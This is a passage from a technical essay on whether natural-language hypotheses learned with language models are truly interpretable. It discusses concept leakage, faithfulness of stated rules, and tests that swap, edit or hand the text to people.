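Xiao and colleagues compare a language model to a general-purpose computer and the written hypothesis to the program it runs. They conclude that the learned function is interpretable because its text is. The comparison is helpful, but real programs often call libraries of code written by others. The one-line program "return large(x) and fluffy(x) and dog(x)" is easy to read, but nearly all the computation happens inside the three functions it calls. The husky sentence has 30 characters, or 240 bits at eight bits each, while Llama-3-70B, the model that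 applied the rules in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, has about 70 billion weights, which take up over a trillion bits at 16 bits each.

A prior that counts words ignores those trillion bits. This is reasonable when a learner compares two guides for the same interpreter, because the interpreter adds the same length to both. But it is misleading to compare the guide with a separate neural network and conclude that 30 characters have replaced millions of weights, since the guide also needs a network.

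An opaque interpreter isn't always a problem. Wang and colleagues point out that nobody fully understands human perception either, yet people often give each other useful descriptions. If a reader and a language model can both recognize a fluffy dog, the reader can predict fairly well how the model will apply the guide. The reader and the model only need to apply it the same way, including in cases unlike those in the training data.

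A model's accurate labels may not come from the written guide it was given. A model that learned about huskies from the internet might recognise the breed and ignore the guide, so its labels would be the same whatever the guide said. It might also follow the guide but treat snow as evidence of a husky, because it has seen so many pictures of huskies in snow. In both cases the labels would be accurate on ordinary photographs, and the reader would wrongly attribute that accuracy to the guide. Calling the breed "type 17" instead of "husky" would prevent some of this. Feng and colleagues took a similar precaution by hiding the names of the bird species from the model that proposed the questions, and Wang and colleagues did so by using creatures that were new to the models.

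### Named answers that carry extra information

Feng and colleagues' learner is a type of concept bottleneck model, which scores an input on several named concepts and then predicts from those scores alone. This design limits what the interpreter can contribute, because it can affect the prediction only through the named scores. But a score can contain information beyond the concept it is named for, which researchers call leakage.

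Feng and colleagues give the example of the question "does this bird have a gray breast?" A person would answer 0 for any bird without one. A model that gives scores between 0 and 1 might answer 0.2 if it sees a blue breast or a gray head. Suppose there are two species, one with a blue breast and the other with a white one. The right answer is 0 for both, so it can't help to tell them apart. If the scores are 0.2 and 0, however, they identify the species perfectly, and a formula can exploit this:

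p(blue-breasted species) = σ(50 · score − 5)

As before, σ turns a number into a probability. The formula gives the blue-breasted species a probability of 0.993 when the score is 0.2 and 0.007 when it is 0. A reader would see the large weight on "gray breast" and conclude that the model identifies the species by a gray breast, which neither species has. Formally, the leakage is the information the score adds about the species once we know whether the breast is gray. Here it is one bit if the species are equally common.

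The risk is greatest when the concept scores and the final prediction are trained together, because training then rewards any score that happens to reveal the label. Feng and colleagues keep the two separate, but they let the language model give a probability when it is unsure. For example, when asked whether a picture of a dog in rainbow-coloured wings showed vibrant feathers, it answered 0.5 and explained that the wings had no feathers, an answer that a person could check.

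One comparison by Feng and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much soft scores matter. An earlier method used a kind of similarity to score 370 concepts that a language model had suggested. When they had a language model judge whether each concept was present instead, accuracy on the bird tasks was 0.555, compared with 0.664 for the image-recognition network. They remark that models with soft scores did less well once every concept had to be fully interpretable. This is only indirect evidence of leakage, since the change may also discard legitimate uncertainty about whether a concept is present. To measure leakage directly, one could replace each soft score with a person's yes-or-no answer for the same picture and see how far accuracy fell.

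Yes-or-no answers reduce leakage but can't rule it out. Ten answers have 1,024 possible combinations, more than enough to encode which of ten species a bird belongs to. If a language model recognises an indigo bunting, it may answer "yes" when asked whether the bird's breast is blue, even if a branch hides the breast. The answer is true of the species, but it comes from the model's knowledge of birds rather than from a view of the breast.

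### Whether models use the rules they state

A language model can also answer directly and state its rule separately, with nothing in its design connecting the two. Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025), in *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*, tested language models on the coloured-shapes task that Ellis had used. The models saw descriptions such as "medium blue rectangle", labelled according to a hidden rule, and had to label new objects. Their answers matched people's at least as well as a Bayesian learner's did, where the Bayesian learner builds logical rules. But the two kinds of model made different predictions about the rules that a learner infers and uses, so Loo and colleagues think a language model is probably not just carrying out the Bayesian method in another form.

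Researchers can't tell which rule a language model is following just because its answers fit well. Even if the model states a rule, it may have labelled the objects by some other process. To test this, researchers can apply the stated rule to each object and check whether the results match the model's labels, including its mistakes. A Bayesian rule learner doesn't need this check because it computes its labels from its rules.

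*HERO'S JOURNEY* (2026) tests language models on text games with hidden rules, scoring how efficiently a model plays and how well it can state the rule. Models that stated the rules better also tended to play better, but the link was much weaker than in people. The rank correlation between the two scores was 0.54 over 48 combinations of model and task, compared with 0.85 for people. The researchers suggest that models can sometimes succeed in other ways, such as by retrieving examples they have already seen. Even a high correlation would not prove that a model uses the rule it states when it plays, since a more capable model might be better at both.

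An older experiment shows that a model can often answer correctly without working out the rule. In *Phenomenal Yet Puzzling*, Qiu, Jiang and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 a set of made-up commands, each with its translation into a sequence of symbols such as colour words. When GPT-4 translated new commands directly, it got 61.7 per cent of them right. But it made at least one mistake in every task, which it would not have done if it had worked out the rules and applied them consistently.

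The work on translated soft prompts suggests a better test than asking a model to explain itself. Kongsomjit and colleagues removed the soft prompt and measured how well the model did with only the translation into words. If an explanation contains what drives the answers, the model should be able to use it in place of the soft prompt. A fluent explanation that merely sounds right would do no better than having none.

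### Giving the same text to another interpreter

We can test how much a hypothesis depends on its interpreter by keeping the text fixed and changing what applies it. Qiu and colleagues did this with the made-up commands. GPT-4 wrote grammar rules for translating them, and a parser, a program that applies such rules mechanically, used the rules on new commands. The parser had no access to the examples, so any success had to come from the written rules. It translated every command correctly in more than 80 per cent of the tasks, while GPT-4 did so in almost none when it applied the same rules itself.

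In this case the text contained the knowledge and the language model was a poor interpreter. Newer models would probably make far fewer mistakes, but the design is still useful because a very simple interpreter can succeed only if the text contains the information it needs. If the interpreter fails, either the text is incomplete or the interpreter can't follow it. A parser, for example, couldn't use the husky guide, however good the guide was.

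Wang and colleagues had three language models each learn a set of rules for assigning the right label to an input, then had each model apply all three sets. In their hardest artificial task, the inputs are meaningless codes such as "x1=A1; x2=B1; x3=C1", so a model's knowledge of the world can't help it.

| Rules written by | Applied by GPT-3.5 | Applied by Gemini | Applied by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
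| GPT-3.5 | 89.8% | 72.7% | 87.5% |
| Gemini | 75.5% | 80.8% | 79.2% |
| GPT-4 | 74.5% | 57.7% | 99.5% |

Each set of rules worked best for the model that wrote it. The differences in the middle row are small compared with the variation between runs, but GPT-4's rules scored 25 points lower when GPT-3.5 applied them and 42 points lower when Gemini did. Those two models may have been too weak to follow complicated rules. The learning method may also have contributed, because it keeps rules that work for the model applying them during learning, including any whose wording suits only that model. GPT-4 applied GPT-3.5's rules almost as well as GPT-3.5 did, which suggests that the weakness of the other models caused much of the drop.

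The same swap on two bird tasks is less informative, because the hypotheses hardly helped even their own author. Every combination scored between 50 and 69 per cent, and guessing between the two species in each task would score about 50.

Success with a second language model isn't conclusive either, because language models can respond to text in ways they share with each other but not with people. *RLPrompt* (2022) searches for the words that make a model perform best, and one of the prompts it found was "Parameters Comparison )=( Compare either". Such prompts often kept working on other models, even ones of a different type. A hypothesis could likewise work for several language models for reasons no person would find by reading it.

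### Letting people apply it

People are the most relevant interpreters because they are supposed to understand the hypothesis. Wang and colleagues gave their learned Palworld descriptions to people with no background in machine-learning research, who used them to label pictures. The people were right 90.4 per cent of the time, compared with 95.7 per cent for the language model using the same descriptions. Wang and colleagues also tested a method that learns a tree of image patches and checks at each branch whether the picture contains something like the patch. Accuracy with those trees was 84.3 per cent when the program applied them and 72.7 per cent when people did.

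This is good evidence that the written descriptions contain most of what the model used. People fell furthest behind the model on two of the seven tasks, where their accuracy was 20 and 22.5 points lower, and they did at least as well as the model on four others. If people and the model labelled the same pictures, the two overall figures imply that they agreed on at least 86 per cent of them. The disagreements would be the most useful cases to study, because they might show where the model relied on something the description doesn't mention.

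Wang and colleagues also had an image generator redraw the creatures while keeping their main features. With the best descriptions, the language model kept 90 to 100 per cent of its original accuracy. This test resembles moving the huskies from snow to grass. A model that relied on the backgrounds rather than the described features should have done much worse if the backgrounds changed.

### Editing the text

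An editing test changes the hypothesis while keeping the interpreter fixed. If the rule is "1 if the digit sum is even", changing "even" to "odd" should reverse every prediction, while translating the rule into French should change none. If the predictions stay the same after the first edit, the interpreter isn't using the text. If the translation changes them, they depend on something in the wording other than its meaning. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used both kinds of edit on their descriptions of activations, with partial success.

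An editing test needs test cases whose labels should change with the edit. In the two-circles task of Zhang and colleagues, the surviving rules put the boundary at radii from 0.45 to 0.69, and all of them classified every test point correctly. Changing the radius from 0.45 to 0.69 should change the label of any point between those distances from the centre, but the test set evidently had no such points. The edit would therefore leave the predictions on that set unchanged, whether or not the interpreter used the radius. Researchers would need to add points between the two radii.

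Edits can also reveal which knowledge comes from the interpreter. Suppose we change the guide to describe a husky as a small, smooth-haired dog. An interpreter that follows the text would reject photographs of real huskies, while one that relies on its own knowledge of the breed would still accept them. If an interpreter accepted half of them, both the text and its background knowledge would be affecting its decisions, and a reader could not predict the result for a particular photograph from the text alone.

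### What has been tried on Bayesian learners

Equations and rule lists largely avoid the problem, because applying them takes only simple arithmetic or logic, which a person can do by hand. Ellis's learner comes close, because Python code produces its predictions. The language model that translates the English into Python can therefore distort the predictions only by mistranslating. Qiu and colleagues, who used a similar step outside a Bayesian learner, inspected the translations and found that they were often faithful to the English rules. Ellis notes that a neural network could replace the Python and allow fuzzier comparisons, but this would bring back an opaque interpreter.

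Feng and colleagues repeated their bird experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku in place of GPT-4o-mini, and accuracy was 0.665 instead of 0.680, so the method doesn't depend on one language model. But the new model chose its own questions as well as answering them, so the result doesn't test the hypotheses themselves. In a separate simulation, they generated outcomes from five known questions about patients' notes, such as whether the patient was unemployed. With 400 records, their method predicted as well as a model given the right questions. The search can find the right questions when they exist, but nobody checked whether people would answer them the same way the language model did. The clinicians who rated the hospital questions did not use them to make predictions.

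Zhang and colleagues used a single language model and left open whether their results would transfer to others. They did not replace the interpreter with a fixed set of rules, ask people to apply the learned rules, or edit the text of those rules. Their digit-sum results are something like an accidental paraphrase test, because the ten final rules were differently worded versions of the same idea. All ten gave the same predictions on all 60 test points in each of three runs. But this is weak evidence about paraphrases in general, because the procedure had already discarded rules that the language model applied badly.

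Swapping the interpreter in such a learner can change the posterior as well as the predictions, because the likelihood of a written rule depends on how well the language model applies it. Suppose the correct digit-sum rule is hard to apply, and the model makes four arithmetic slips in 40 examples. Zhang and colleagues divide a rule's likelihood by 19 for each mistake, so the slips cut it by a factor of about 130,000. A slightly wrong rule that was easier to apply and led to only two mistakes would have 361 times as much weight. With a more accurate interpreter, the correct rule would have the greater weight. The weights therefore measure how well a rule works with a particular interpreter, and a reader who treats them as probabilities that the rules are true will sometimes be misled.

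The missing tests would take little computation. Applying ten final rules to 60 test points takes 600 calls to a second language model, and a program could apply the simplest rules exactly. Researchers could first keep the original weights to see whether the predictions change, then recalculate the weights to see whether a different rule gets the highest weight. People could apply a sample of the same rules, though some rules would need expert readers. Xiao and colleagues' rule for chest X-rays mentions "pneumatocele formation", which most people couldn't recognise. Radiologists could, and they could also mark the images on which the model's diagnosis doesn't follow from its written rule.
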